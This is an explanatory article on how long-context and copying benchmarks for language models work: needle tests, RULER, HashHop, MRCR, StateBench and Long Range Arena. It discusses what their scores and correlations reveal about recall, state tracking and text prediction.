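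A model that scores high on the needle test may not use the rest of its input reliably. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. One weakness of the needle test is that the question often shares words with the hidden fact. NoLiMa, a variant described in nrehiew's *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, removes most of this overlap, so the model has to infer how the question and the fact are connected.

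RULER goes further, with 13 tasks that cover retrieval, following chains of references, combining information from many places, and answering questions (Mai and Attia, 2025, *HELM Long Context*). SubQ 1.1 Small scored 99.1% on RULER at 128,000 tokens. A later model, described in Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), scored 92.6% at 4 million.

### Two million tokens through ten vectors

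A network can pass a one-item test with very little memory. Bulatov, Kuratov and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Attention*, built a Recurrent Memory Transformer from BERT, a pretrained language model that reads at most 512 tokens at once. They cut the input into segments of 499 tokens and added ten memory vectors to each. After BERT processes a segment, only the updated memory vectors pass to the next segment.

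The input was prose with one or two added facts, such as "Daniel went back to the hallway", and a question at the end. In the easiest version, a single fact came first, and in the others, the facts appeared at random places. Bulatov and colleagues trained the network on a single segment, then added another each time it had learned the current length, up to seven. They tested it on up to 4,096 segments, or 2,043,904 tokens, and found that it still retrieved the facts well, although questions that needed two facts were harder.

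The answers contained little information because the network only had to choose from a fixed set of options. With six possible places, an answer contains 2.6 bits. The network had also learned in training what kind of sentence was relevant. Plots of its attention show it writing a fact to memory when one appears and leaving the memory unchanged when a segment contains none. Selective copying tests the same skill but requires the network to store much more information.

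By the counting bound, the same network would almost never copy Perceiver AR's string exactly, even though the whole copy sequence is only a fifteenth as long as the one in the fact test. At BERT's standard size, a vector has 768 numbers, so ten vectors hold 245,760 bits at 32 bits per number, less than half of what the string contains.

A model could also copy well but fail to find a fact in a long input. If Perceiver AR learned to read from a fixed position for each output, as its design suggests, that rule would not help it find a fact that could be anywhere. Conversely, the commercial models that miscopied repetitive strings in 2026 belong to a generation that finds needles almost perfectly. A needle is usually unlike the text around it, so a search by content finds one clear match, whereas in a repetitive string it finds many.

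HashHop, a test by the company Magic, combines features of both kinds of task. As The Decoder describes it, the model reads pairs of random hashes (strings of characters that can't be compressed) and has to complete a randomly chosen pair. Any pair could be chosen, so the model has to keep them all, as in a copy task, but it outputs only one. Harder versions require it to follow a chain from one hash to another. In *100M Token Context Windows*, Magic reports that its model had perfect recall up to 32 million tokens on chains of one to six steps. At 100 million tokens, recall was between 85% and 95%.

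### Similar items and changing values

A test becomes harder when several items fit the description. In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the model reads a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and has to return the response to a particular one, as LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* explains. A search by content finds all of them, so the model also has to keep track of their order. The version with eight similar items separated models clearly in early 2026, but scores then rose quickly. The March figures come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) and the September figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

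| Model | Published | Input length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | 1 million | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Retrieving one of several similar items is therefore close to solved at these lengths.

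Tasks in which the information changes remain difficult. Ai2's *StateBench*, introduced in November 2026, has four levels, which correspond to ways of assigning variables in a program. At the easiest level, a variable keeps its first value, so the model only has to look it up. At the second, the model has to find the variable's latest value. The third adds updates such as x = x + 5, and the hardest also lets variables swap values, so one missed step can make the answer wrong. The test inputs contain between 8 and 64,000 assignments, according to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026).

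Almost all the open models Ai2 tested did well at the easiest level. They became less accurate on longer inputs at the second level and did no better than chance at the hardest. Frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, also failed at the harder levels as the inputs got longer.

Copying skill doesn't predict success on such tasks, and the rankings can reverse. When Ai2 trained models directly on StateBench, recurrent and hybrid models handled much longer inputs than transformers. Zuhri and colleagues found a similar reversal with small networks of 150,000 to 200,000 parameters. Standard transformers and several relatives of DeltaNet did best at copying, while the LSTM and GRU did poorly. On two tasks that require a running result, adding numbers and combining rearrangements, the LSTM and GRU did much better than the others, and attention models and linear recurrent networks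 had almost zero accuracy.

### Rankings that depend on training

A synthetic test can also mislead about the ability it is meant to measure, because the ranking may depend on how the networks were trained. Amos, Berant and Gupta showed this in *Never Train from Scratch* using Long Range Arena, a set of six classification tasks with inputs of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Transformers had done badly on it, which encouraged the development of state-space models such as S4.

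In those comparisons, every network started from random parameters. Amos and colleagues first trained each network to fill in hidden tokens in the task's own training inputs, then trained it on the task as usual. This adds no new data. The average accuracies were:

| Network | From random parameters | After the extra stage |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with rotary encoding | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| S4 | 86.1% | 86.8% |

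The gap between the transformer and S4 shrank from 11.8 percentage points to about half a point, and the transformer now beat S4 on three of the six tasks. The benefit remained when both procedures used the same amount of computation. Most of S4's lead therefore came from a better starting point for learning, which the transformer could acquire from the data.

Long Range Arena has no copy task, and a random payload contains no patterns for a network to learn in advance. But the extra stage also raised a smaller transformer's score from 36% to 60% on ListOps, where the network evaluates nested operations on random digits. Copy scores also depend heavily on training, as Perceiver AR's smaller runs and DeltaNet's fine-tuning showed, so a low copy score after one training procedure is weak evidence that an architecture can't copy.

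### Copying, recall and language modelling

Researchers disagree about whether small synthetic tasks predict performance at scale. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) defends them, citing earlier work in which architectures' rankings on a set of such tasks, including selective copying, predicted their performance as large language models. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026) argues that copying and recall tasks are easy to solve and give limited insight into models at scale.

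Both views can be right about different models. Failure on an easy task can reveal a real weakness, but the task is no use for comparing models that all pass it. Designers can also build a model specifically to do well on the test. Gonon and colleagues point out that researchers built Hyena and some state-space models to match attention on associative recall. Some versions of that task also allow shortcuts. If the same few keys recur in all the training examples, for instance, a network can memorise them instead of learning a general search. Transformers still did much better than the alternatives on a task that Gonon and colleagues designed without such shortcuts.

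Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, trained 17 language models on the same text, some with only Mamba or only attention layers and some with both. They then measured how three abilities were related: predicting text in 16,000-token sequences, commonsense reasoning, and recall, which they averaged over eight datasets.

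| Abilities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Text prediction and reasoning | 0.814 |
| Recall and reasoning | 0.697 |
| Recall and text prediction | 0.542 |

A correlation of 0.542 means that differences in recall account for about 29% of the variation in text prediction. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 17 models. If the models were independent, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.1 and 0.8, but models with similar designs had similar scores, so the uncertainty is probably greater. The recall datasets are not copy tests, so the link between copying and text prediction could be stronger or weaker. In Jelassi and colleagues' comparison of Pythia and Mamba, the Mamba models predicted text slightly better but copied much worse, which suggests that the link can be weak.

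A weak correlation is also a reason to test recall separately, because a model may predict text well but recall poorly. But training for the test can make its score less informative. Lee and colleagues note that fine-tuning on needle tests improves recall but often makes models worse at other tasks. When they instead continued training on ordinary text with paraphrased sentences added, recall improved with little or no loss in reasoning.
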